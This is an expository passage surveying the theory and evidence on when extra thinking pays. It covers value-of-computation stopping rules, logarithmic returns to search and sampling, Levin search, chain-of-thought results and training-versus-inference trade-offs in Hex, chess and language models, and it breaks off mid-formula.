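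*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to work on the value of information in the 1960s. I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that chess programs use it to control their search. Hay and colleagues study a thinker who, before choosing, can simulate the result of one option at a time, as many times as it likes. Each simulation reduces the thinker's payoff by c. They prove that the best policy's average number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c.

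In one of their examples, option A succeeds half the time, and option B's success rate is either one-third or two-thirds, with equal probability. Each simulated success of B doubles the odds that B is the better option, and each failure halves them. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to keep simulating B until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and leads to the better option 80% of the time. The policy is again the drift-diffusion rule with two bounds, but now the cost of thinking sets the bounds.

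Knowing B's true success rate would be worth 0.083, so the average number of simulations cannot exceed 17, although a single run has no upper limit. After ten successes and ten failures, the thinker has spent 0.10, which is more than perfect knowledge was worth. But the successes and failures cancel out and the 0.10 cannot be recovered, so the thinker has exactly as much reason to continue as at the start.

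### Why looking one step ahead can fail

A thinker can calculate the exact value of a computation only by knowing the best way to continue after it, which is itself a planning problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that solving this problem optimally is intractable, though planning one's thinking to some extent can be better than not planning it at all or solving the problem fully. The simplest shortcut is the one-step or "myopic" rule, under which a thinker stops when the next computation, taken alone, isn't worth its cost.

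The one-step rule stops too early in the example with options A and B. The first simulation is worth 0.028, so the thinker runs it. If it succeeds, B moves ahead. Another success would strengthen the preference for B, and a failure would only produce a tie, so no single result can make A the better choice. The next simulation, taken alone, is therefore worth nothing, and the thinker stops even if simulations take almost no effort, having gained only a third of the value of perfect knowledge.

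It also fails when gains come late. Take a problem that needs two insights in sequence, each arriving at an average rate of one per hour, with M = 100 and c = 10 as before. The chance of success after t hours is 1 − (1 + t)e^(−t). The first minute adds 0.014 to the expected payoff and costs 0.17, so someone who decides minute by minute never starts. The first five hours add 26, 33, 21, 11 and 5, so someone who decides hour by hour works for four hours and nets 51, almost exactly the best possible result. The same rule gives opposite advice depending on the size of the step. (In economics, Radner and Stiglitz found a related result about very small amounts of information.)

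Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Whenever the rule calls for another computation, the best policy does too. If the rule calls for stopping now and in every situation that more thinking could lead to, then stopping is optimal. The rule is therefore reliable where returns diminish steadily, as on the exponential curve.

Looking further ahead avoids these mistakes but takes more work. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option with a known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They show that the best policy never uses more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. Working out that policy takes more computation as c gets smaller. At c = 0.001, the limit is 247 simulations, and a program has to examine about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures. At c = 0.0001, it has to examine about 3.1 million.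 They suggest that the full calculation suits cases where c is high, as in large simulation experiments, or where the decision is critical.

They also propose a compromise that considers any number of further simulations, but only for one option at a time. In a test with 25 options, this policy did much better than every other method they tried, counting both poor choices and the cost of simulations. The one-step rule soon got stuck because no single simulation could change the choice.

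Their test in the board game Go used rougher estimates of the value of information. They modified a strong Go program to stop simulating once another simulation seemed to have too little value, and to save the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations allowed per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the standard version, equivalent to about 100 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations. Stopping early led to poor moves when too few simulations were allowed, and the saved simulations added little to later moves when the allowance was very large.

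### What cost-benefit reasoning assumes about the thinker

These models are instructions for an ideal thinker. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, ask instead when a real person's decisions to stop thinking can be described as weighing costs against benefits. In their framework, a person can act now or think one step further, possibly for an extra payment. They state axioms about which of these the person prefers, including:

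- Scope: people don't think about a problem where every action pays the same, and adding a sum that doesn't depend on the action never changes whether they think.
- Cost-independence: the payment that would just persuade someone to think about a problem where the choice doesn't matter is the same for all such problems.
- Continuity: if some payment is enough to make a person think further, another payment leaves them exactly indifferent.
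- Consequentialism: a person values stopping now at the payoff from the action they would now choose.

The axioms, together with some standard conditions on preferences, imply that people behave as if they compare a value of reasoning with its cost. In the working-paper version, Penta and Alaoui call the properties needed for this result weak and intuitive. These properties don't require the person to calculate anything consciously or to judge correctly how much further thought would help, so someone who always overestimates the benefit of another hour of thinking can satisfy all of them.

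The basic version also assumes that the person looks only one step ahead. In an extension with the same main title, Alaoui and Penta (2021) describe someone who looks two steps ahead, which requires much stronger assumptions. Each step of thinking must provide true information, which the person remembers and uses to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The person must also correctly anticipate whether they will want to take the second step after seeing the result of the first. Suppose the first step costs 10 and achieves nothing alone, while the second also costs 10 and improves the decision by 40. Someone who looks one step ahead stops immediately, but someone who looks two steps ahead takes the first step because the second offers a net gain of 30. If the second step cost 35, its net gain would be only 5, less than the cost of the first step, and both would stop.

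Some behaviour doesn't fit the cost-benefit description. Alaoui and Penta's examples include choking under pressure, where higher stakes make people think worse. If the stakes themselves make thinking harder, its cost depends on the payoffs, which violates cost-independence. The prizes that slowed people down on the hard version of Glucksberg's candle puzzle may have had a similar effect.

### Whether chess players think where it pays

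Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people spend their thinking time where it helps most. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019, under 11 time limits. They left out early moves, which players often prepare in advance, and late moves of very long games.

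They measured the benefit of thinking in each position with the chess program Stockfish. They compared the move it chooses after a minimal search with the move it chooses after a search 15 levels deep, at which it plays above grandmaster level. The benefit is the difference between the two moves in the chance of winning, as estimated by the deep search. In one position, the minimal search has Black's queen capture a pawn, but the deep search shows that this allows a winning attack, so the benefit is large. When both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

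At all 11 time limits, players spent longer on positions where thinking had a larger benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Both increases are about 1% of the starting time.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. For each of five candidate moves, they assumed a spread of possible values around the shallow search's estimate, with a wider spread where the shallow and deep estimates differed more. This measure predicted thinking times better. Players took longer over positions with a high expected benefit even when the deep search confirmed the first choice. However, the researchers used the deep search to set the spread, so the measure includes information that no player had.

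Russek and colleagues used the games to measure the cost of thinking as the drop in a player's chance of winning when there is less time on the clock. This cost rises more than proportionally with the time spent, and it depends on how much time is left. A player who weighed it correctly would think longer about more valuable positions, but by smaller and smaller increments, and would think longer in games with more time. The real players did both, but that doesn't show that they spent the right amount of time. They responded less to the time left on their clocks than the calculated policy would, and they were slowest in the middle of the game, whereas the policy would speed up steadily as time ran down. Russek and colleagues also note that decision times often increase by smaller and smaller increments as the number of options or the difficulty of the choice grows, regardless of the cost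 of time.

Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest. Russek and colleagues conclude that deciding when to think is part of expertise. To check that the shallow search didn't simply resemble strong players' first impressions, they replaced it with a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the result held. But that check changed only the starting move. The benefit was still the gain to a thinker who finds what Stockfish finds, which a weak player may never do. In the stopping-time example, a thinker with r = 0.1 is right to spend no time on a problem where a thinker with r = 0.2 should spend 3.5 hours. Some of the weaker players who moved quickly in critical positions may therefore have judged correctly that more time wouldn't help them.

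## Why longer search usually pays logarithmically

The stopping rules in the last section took the learning curve as given. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* sketches several mechanisms that could explain why so many of these curves look logarithmic, with each doubling of effort adding roughly the same improvement. Some of these mechanisms are supported by a proof, while others come close to assuming the logarithmic pattern they are meant to explain.

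### The best of k attempts

One way to use more thinking time is to make k attempts at a problem and keep the best. Let X₁, …, X_k be the qualities of the attempts, all from the same distribution. Let M(s) be the average of e^(sX), which statisticians call the moment-generating function, and suppose it is finite for some s > 0. Then

e^(s·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(s·max)] ≤ E[e^(sX₁) + … + e^(sX_k)] = k·M(s).

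The first step is Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials). The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

E[max] ≤ (ln k + ln M(s))/s.

For any fixed s, doubling k raises this limit by 0.69/s, so the expected value of the best attempt grows at most logarithmically with k. The limit holds even if the attempts aren't independent, so deliberately varying them cannot beat it. But every attempt must come from the same distribution, so the limit doesn't cover a thinker whose later attempts get better because of the earlier ones.

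For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, M(s) = e^(σ²s²/2), and the limit is ln k/s + σ²s/2. It is lowest at s = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). The table compares this limit with the true average of the best attempt, and adds two other distributions:

| Attempts k | Normal (σ = 1), limit | Normal (σ = 1), true average | Exponential (mean 1) | Pareto (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
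| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |

In the normal case, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97 and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, so returns are a little worse than logarithmic. In the exponential case, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

A result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) helps explain the logarithm. After K attempts, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K for any continuous distribution. The average number of record-breaking attempts, counting the first, is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which comes to 2.9 in 10 attempts, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. This number grows roughly with the logarithm of K, but the size of each improvement depends on the distribution. With an exponential distribution, each record beats the last by the same average amount. With a normal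 distribution, the improvements get smaller, and with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they shrink so fast that the best attempt never passes 1.

### When a few attempts are far better than the rest

The proof fails for heavy-tailed distributions, where very large values are common enough to make M(s) infinite for every positive s. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an attempt's quality exceeds x is x^(−α), for x of at least 1. The best of k attempts typically lies near the value that one attempt in k exceeds. Setting x^(−α) = 1/k gives

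typical best = k^(1/α).

With α = 2, making a hundred times as many attempts makes the best one about ten times as good. This growth is much faster than logarithmic, but whenever α is above 1, each extra attempt still adds less than the one before. When α is below 1, each extra attempt adds more by the formula, but the average quality of even a single attempt is then infinite, so there is no finite expected return to calculate.

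The thinker also has to recognise the best attempt. Suppose α = 2 and a reviewer can tell whether an attempt's quality is above 10 but cannot rank the attempts that are. Those attempts have an average quality of 20, so the reviewer, choosing among them at random, averages 20 from either 1,000 or 10,000 attempts. A perfect judge averages 56 from 1,000 and 177 from 10,000. Finer judgement helps little with ten attempts, because usually none is above 10, but it helps a great deal with ten thousand.

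Whether a tail is heavy depends on the measure of quality. If a designer's attempts follow an exponential distribution on some points scale, and each extra point multiplies profit by a constant factor, the profits follow a Pareto distribution. Making more attempts then has logarithmic returns in points and power-law returns in money.

### Working on the best ideas first

A thinker may add up the yields of several lines of inquiry rather than keep only the best one. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* assumes that the thinker starts with the most promising line and that promise ranges over many orders of magnitude. If the first line is worth 1 and each later line is worth half as much as the one before, the total is 1.5 after two lines and 1.875 after four, and it never passes 2. The curve has the same shape as in the earlier ceiling model, but the limit comes from the problem rather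 than the thinker.

A wide range of promise isn't enough to give this result. Suppose the nth best line is worth 1/n. Promise still ranges over many orders of magnitude, but the total is 2.9 after 10 lines and 7.5 after 1,000, and it grows logarithmically without limit. If the nth line is worth 1/√n, the total grows roughly as 2√n. How the total grows depends on how many modest ideas there are for each excellent one, and the post concedes that this model largely assumes its conclusion.

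For returns to diminish, the thinker must also be able to rank the lines in advance. Someone who tries five lines worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in random order gains an average of 6.2 from each, whether it comes first or last. Average returns are then constant, but the total at any point is never higher than if the best lines had come first. In this model, diminishing returns result from good judgement about where to start.

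### Looking further ahead

A planner with b options at each step has b^d possible plans of d steps. Examining N of them therefore allows a depth of

d = ln N/ln b,

and looking one step further takes b times the work. Take b = 36, close to the average number of legal moves in a chess position. A million positions then give a depth of 3.9 moves, and doubling the work adds 0.19.

Chess programs reduce the work with alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move the program has already examined. If the program always looks at the strongest moves first, the work falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), as if each position had only 6 legal moves. Searching a million positions now reaches a depth of 7.7, and doubling the work adds 0.39. Pruning doubles the depth gained from each doubling of work, but depth still grows logarithmically.

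A program without pruning would need to search about N² positions to reach the depth that a program with pruning reaches with N. If the program with pruning searches a million positions, the other needs about a trillion. In the rate model, a weaker thinker needs a constant multiple of the stronger one's time to match it. With these two programs, the multiple grows as the stronger one thinks longer, although the weaker one can always match it given enough time.

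Even with better judgement, search may still grow exponentially. Helmert and Röger's *How Good is Almost Perfect?* studied programs, such as A*, that look for the shortest plan using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It found that even if the estimate is never wrong by more than a small constant, these programs must examine exponentially many states in several standard planning problems. In one of these, GRIPPER, a robot carries balls between rooms. It can take the balls in almost any order, so the number of half-finished states that lie on some shortest plan grows exponentially with the number of balls. A program whose estimates are slightly too low has to examine them all before it can rule out a shorter plan. Much of the difficulty comes from proving that the plan is the shortest, since finding one is easy.

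The formula for depth gives logarithmic returns only if each extra step of foresight adds the same value. If each step instead multiplies the value of the plan by g, value grows as N^(ln g/ln b). With g = 2 and b = 6, the exponent is 0.39, so value grows faster than logarithmically but returns still diminish. Returns would increase only if g were larger than b, so that each extra step multiplied the value by more than it multiplied the work.

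*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* compares logarithmic returns with forecasting a chaotic system. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by two days, and extending it by twenty days requires an initial error about a thousand times smaller. The comparison is loose, as the post's author recognises, because precision is not the same as computation, and more thinking cannot supply a missing measurement.

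### Levin search

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, puts capability and time into one equation. It applies to problems whose answers a program can check. The searcher runs every possible program at once and gives each program of length ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total time. If one of them would find the answer in T steps, the search as a whole finds it within about

2^ℓ · T steps.

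An ordinary computer has to alternate between programs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version that doubles the time in each round and runs the shortest programs first, which increases the total running time by at most another factor of 2.

If the solution is a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about 1.1 trillion steps. If it is a 20-bit program with the same running time, the search takes about a billion, or 1,024 times fewer. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

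log₂(search time) = ℓ + log₂ T.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, uses the smallest value of this sum over all suitable programs as a measure of complexity. Each doubling of search time lets the search reach programs one bit longer, so returns, measured in program length, grow logarithmically.

A searcher that knows something about the problem can use that knowledge, as well as program length, to divide its time among programs. *The New AI* explains that if the right program takes T steps to run and gets a share P of the time, the search takes about T/P steps. Knowledge that doubles P halves the search time, so one bit of guidance replaces one doubling of thinking time. In this model, capability, measured in bits, affects the rate of search but sets no ceiling on what it can find, because every program eventually gets run.

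In practice, the wait can be so long that it limits what a search can find. A 100-bit program holds about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Even if the program runs in a single step, an unguided searcher that performs a billion steps a second needs about 40 trillion years to find it, but one whose knowledge supplies 60 of the bits needs 18 minutes.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this reasoning to language models. They show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the algorithmic mutual information between the training data and the solution. This is roughly the number of bits by which having the data shortens the solution's description, so ten shared bits can make the search about a thousand times faster. They also show that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program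 for the process that generated the data. If that program is 10 bits long, training can make the search at most about a thousand times faster, however much data there is.

These results require a checker. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that Levin search is effective only when checking is fast, and Achille and Soatto acknowledge that in most real problems the solver must also learn from data what counts as a good answer. They also point out that a solver with a checker and unlimited time needs no learning, so accuracy figures that ignore time can fail to reveal brute force. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* similarly notes that, for language models, a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic computation axis could come from either better reasoning or brute-force sampling.

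### Guidance at each step, and subgoals

Levin tree search, set out in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), applies the same idea to a tree of choices. A policy gives each choice a probability, and the search visits positions in order of their depth divided by the probability of the path to them. It finds a solution at depth d with path probability π in at most about d/π visits. With 20 two-way choices and a policy that gives the right option 50% each time, the limit is 21 million visits. A policy that gives it 90% lowers the limit to 165. For 40 choices, the limits are 44 trillion and 2,700. The work grows much more slowly with the better policy, but still exponentially, since each further choice multiplies it by a little over 1.1. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies this method to the partial solutions that a language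 model proposes.

The exponential can disappear when the thinker can recognise progress. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree with 100 two-way choices and a single solution among its 2^100 endings. The tree has 1,000 marked positions halfway down, and the solution lies below only one of them. A searcher can find all the marks in about 2^50 steps and then search below each in turn. The whole search takes at most about 1,001 × 2^51 steps, over 500 billion times fewer than 2^100.

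One search algorithm divides its time among searches that start from different positions, according to how promising each looks. In the best case, with q good starting points, a search that would otherwise take T steps takes on the order of q·T^(1/q). If T is a trillion and q is 4, that is a few thousand steps. In a proof, a useful lemma could serve as one of these starting points.

Suppose a true mark appears every ten choices and there are no false marks. Each stretch of ten choices then takes about 2,000 visits, and doubling the depth only doubles the work, so returns are constant. False marks weaken this result. Orseau and colleagues prove that if marks lie up to *a* steps apart and there are *q* of them in the whole tree, any algorithm may need an average of (*q* + 1)·2^(*a*−1) visits. If the number of false marks grows exponentially with depth, so does the work.

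### Combining ideas

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast with their size. From 100 components, a thinker can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million sets of four. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* derives logarithmic returns from this growth by assuming that each extra component adds about the same value and that there are about as many good combinations of each size. Good combinations therefore make up a smaller share of the total as size increases. If their number grew as fast as the total, larger ones would be no harder to find.

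Jones treats the growing number of combinations as a supply of attempts. He starts from Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of economic growth, in which researchers draw ideas from a distribution and the economy uses the best one. If the number of draws, K, grows exponentially and the distribution is Pareto with shape parameter α, productivity grows as K^(1/α), which gives steady percentage growth. With a thin exponential tail, productivity grows only as ln K, so it rises by a constant amount each year and its growth rate falls towards zero.

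In Jones's version, ideas are recipes that either include or exclude each of N ingredients, so there are K = 2^N recipes. If their productivities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best recipe has a productivity of about N·ln 2, which is proportional to the number of ingredients. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and a best productivity of about 14, while forty give about a trillion and a best of about 28. If the number of ingredients grows at 2% a year, so does the best productivity, even though the tail is thin. With a normal distribution, the best productivity grows at 1% a year, because it grows with √N. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail is slightly heavier than the exponential's, growth accelerates.

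Combinatorial growth in recipes beats logarithmic returns to thinking only if evaluating a recipe takes almost no time. The 21st ingredient creates as many new recipes as the first twenty did together. If each recipe takes a minute to evaluate, adding that ingredient doubles the total time spent, and returns are logarithmic again. The model avoids this by assuming that research effort adds ingredients at a manageable rate and that researchers learn the productivity of every resulting recipe.

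Jones replies that people can dismiss most combinations immediately, as the economist George Akerlof did with "chicken ice cream", and that chess grandmasters find good moves among enormous numbers of possibilities. The 21st ingredient adds a million new recipes, but by the 1/K rule, on average only 0.69 of those recipes beats the best so far. Someone who could go straight to the promising recipes would do about the same amount of work for each new ingredient. But this skill is a form of capability, and the model assumes it.

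Jones uses patent counts as evidence. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of record-breaking ideas, while the combinatorial model predicts a rising one. US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and 186,000 in 2019. Jones acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what a patent represents. Patent counts also reflect how many good ideas people found, not how much thought they spent rejecting bad ones.

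### One long chain or many short ones

Best-of-k attempts are parallel thinking, but the theory of language models also has results on serial thinking. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations can build on one another before it produces a token. A chain of thought relaxes this limit because the model writes intermediate tokens and then reads them back. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that T intermediate tokens raise the number of possible serial computations to T.

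*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates the number of chain-of-thought steps to the problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve more inherently serial problems. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers of a certain design can solve exactly the problems in P, the class ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that transformers can simulate any Turing machine when the number of steps is unlimited.

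These theorems concern what some transformer could do with the right weights as inputs grow without limit. Training may not find those weights. The theorems also don't give the gain from another thousand tokens on a particular problem. The claim that chains of thought are necessary for many of these problems rests on unproved conjectures about circuits.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares long and short chains on a task where a model receives a list of the links in a network and has to work out which of two endpoints connects to a starting point. They prove that one chain of polynomial length is enough for every such network, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing. The proof assumes that the transformer has bounded depth and limited precision, and that constant-depth circuits (the class TC⁰) cannot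 solve every problem that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory (the class L).

For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which the thinker learns about the network only by asking for the neighbours of one point at a time. If the network consists of two separate paths of length L, the thinker can always find the answer with L − 1 questions, but is right exactly half the time with (L − 2)/2 or fewer. They support this model with experiments and earlier research, but have not proved that it holds for transformers.

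Their other example is a network with d forks in a row, each offering a short route of l links and a long one of 2l. The thinker can ask only about points it has already reached. With 200 forks, their theorem guarantees at least 98% accuracy with 480·l questions but allows at most 50.25% with 240·l, even though 240·l is more than the length of the shortest path. If errors are independent, a majority vote needs about 7,500 of the shorter runs to reach 67% accuracy, and more than a billion if there are 400 forks.

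Small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. On networks with five forks, models that had learned to write only the shortest path never produced a valid one, while models that had learned to explore and backtrack always did. The advantage of longer reasoning depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting did much worse than sequential reasoning on long execution tasks, but *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that forcing models to keep thinking sometimes lowered their accuracy, while parallel sampling maintained or raised it.

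On a single network of this kind, returns to a longer chain increase for a while. Accuracy barely rises over the first half of the 480·l questions, makes nearly all its gains over the second half, and has little room to improve after that. Across networks of different sizes, though, the longest path a chain can follow grows only in proportion to the chain's length. This constant return is better than logarithmic but not increasing. The return on computation is lower because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for a long chain grows with the square of its length, and doubling the path takes four times as much.

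Mirtaheri and colleagues saw diminishing returns once chains were long enough, and extra samples then became the more efficient way to improve. Their exponential result describes how many short chains are needed to replace a long one, not how much is gained by making a long chain longer.

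## Trading training for thinking time

Levin search gives a theoretical exchange rate between knowledge and search. To measure such a rate, an experimenter has to vary skill and thinking time separately and find combinations that perform equally well. Researchers first did this with games, because results against other players measure strength and a programmer can set the exact length of a search.

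Chess programmers had faced the same choice for decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) describes most chess programs as a balance between looking further ahead and evaluating positions more carefully. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, could calculate 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) relied less on deep search and more on a trained neural network's evaluation of each position.

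### The Elo scale

Chess ratings use a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo invented. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the predicted odds of winning are 10^(D/400) to 1. This corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and about 120 points double them. Elo is therefore a rescaled logit, with 174 points per logit unit. If each doubling of thinking time adds the same number of points, returns are logarithmic on this scale. A program whose odds of winning were proportional to its thinking time, as in the first rate model, would gain about 120 points per doubling.

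### Training against search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) describes experiments that varied both training and thinking time in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero's method, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and ran about 700 million games between them. The rating scale set perfect play at zero, so weaker programs had negative ratings.

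For the best network at each level of training compute, a tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo until play was nearly perfect. That is about 150 Elo per doubling, or a 70% score against an opponent with half the compute. Jones puts this score at roughly two-thirds and compares Hex to a much simpler game, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute also wins that game two-thirds of the time. Playing Hex might therefore amount to picking the best of many strategies, but Jones acknowledges that the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

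Jones then took networks trained for the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search tree from 1 position to 512. Ten times more training replaced about 15 times as much search. In symbols, combinations of equal strength satisfy

C^1.18 · S = constant,

where C is training compute and S is the compute spent on search for each move, since 10^1.18 is about 15. Suppose a network needs a 64-position search to reach some rating. With ten times the training, a network of the same size would need about 4 positions, and with 34 times the training it would need 1. The exchange stops there, because the program has to evaluate at least one position.

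This rate compares proportional changes in training and search, not absolute amounts. Jones suggests that search can replace training so easily because extra search has to improve only one move, while extra training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. The program must repeat the extra search for each move, however, whereas the extra training happens only once.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that the rate depends on playing strength: making up for a tenfold cut in training took about 40 times as much search among weak programs, but only about 5 times as much among strong ones. Near perfect play, one could no longer be traded for the other. Larger networks alone could not get past about −500 Elo, which corresponds to an expected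 score of 5% against a perfect player, so further progress required search.

### What another doubling buys in chess

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The finished network played against versions of Stockfish with known ratings, using different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above |
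|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the drop from 141 to 57 is clear but the drop from 57 to 41 may be noise. The two largest searches also explored several lines at once, which is faster but means each line is chosen with less information.

Chess programmers often quote a gain of 70 Elo per doubling of thinking time. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, shows that the gain depends heavily on the starting time. In older tests with one minute per player, eight times as much time added 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Tests with ten seconds per player imply about 131 per doubling. Two smaller experiments gave very different results. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* found that halving Stockfish's time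 cost it only 14 points, while *Diminishing return* found that looking one half-move further, which took twice as long, added 93. Each used only about 100 games, so either result could be off by tens of points.

Factors other than search also contribute to the shrinking gain. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns also depend on the value of the position and on how well the program evaluates positions. Draws shrink Elo differences too. In Stockfish's one-minute tests, version 17 led version 14 by 164 Elo points from one set of openings but by 72 from another, where most pairs of games were tied.

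Newer versions of Stockfish gain less from extra time. In very fast games, version 7 gained 38 points from 20% more time, and version 15 gained about 25. Newer versions are also harder for older ones to match by thinking longer. When version 17 had ten seconds, version 14 needed between six and eight times as long to match it. When version 17 had one minute, version 14 still trailed by 46 points with eight times as long. The project estimates that version 14 would need 16 times as long to match it, but the testers did not measure that far. The multiple of time needed also grew in the earlier comparison between searches with and without pruning.

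Measuring how much people gain from slow chess is harder. It requires an outside standard, because Elo measures only differences between players. If everyone played equally worse in fast games, a separate rating list for those games would not show it. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses Stockfish 8 as the standard, and rates it at about 3,150 when searching to a depth of 21. The top-rated human in January 2020 had a rating of 2,872, so the Elo formula predicts that Stockfish would score 83% against that player.

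Even with a good standard, slow moves may look worse than fast ones because players spend longer on difficult positions. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) measures difficulty by how many positions a chess program must examine to reach a given depth. It also accounts for the time left on the clock and the gap between the best move and the next best. These measures make the comparison fairer, but records of ordinary games cannot provide an exchange rate like the one for Hex. That would require players of different strengths to face the same positions with different amounts of time.

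### Exchange curves for machine-learning models

Villalobos and Atkinson drew curves of equal performance for several techniques, with training compute on one axis and inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce an answer) on the other. For each curve they measured the stretch over which the marginal exchange rate was better than 6 to 1:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
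|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search in Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing unimportant connections after training) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Repeated sampling with costly checking | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The two rows on sampling rest mainly on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each coding problem. When checking was limited, the system could submit only ten candidates and chose them with an imperfect filter, so further samples eventually stopped helping. When checking was easy, it could test every candidate.

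The millionfold figure is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson reached it by extending their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in it. On an easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off even when a problem counted as solved if any sample was correct. For most tasks, they expect each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining techniques might bring the reduction to a factor of 100 to 1,000.

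They did not fit a curve for chain of thought, because they had little data on how its benefits grew with more computation. Their estimates predate language models that vary how long they reason.

### A small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this exchange on 500 competition mathematics problems. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had extra computation with a model about 14 times larger that gave a single answer without extra thinking.

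The smaller model used the extra computation either to revise its own answers or to generate many possible solutions while a second trained model scored each step to guide the search. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty bands by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 tries, and chose the best strategy for each band. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

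To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute, including training. Let N be the smaller model's number of parameters, M the ratio of the two sizes, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens the larger model will produce over its lifetime. Training the smaller model takes about 6ND operations, and producing T tokens with it takes about 2NT. The larger model needs M times as much for both. If the smaller model spends everything it saves on inference, it can use

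M + 3(M − 1)/R

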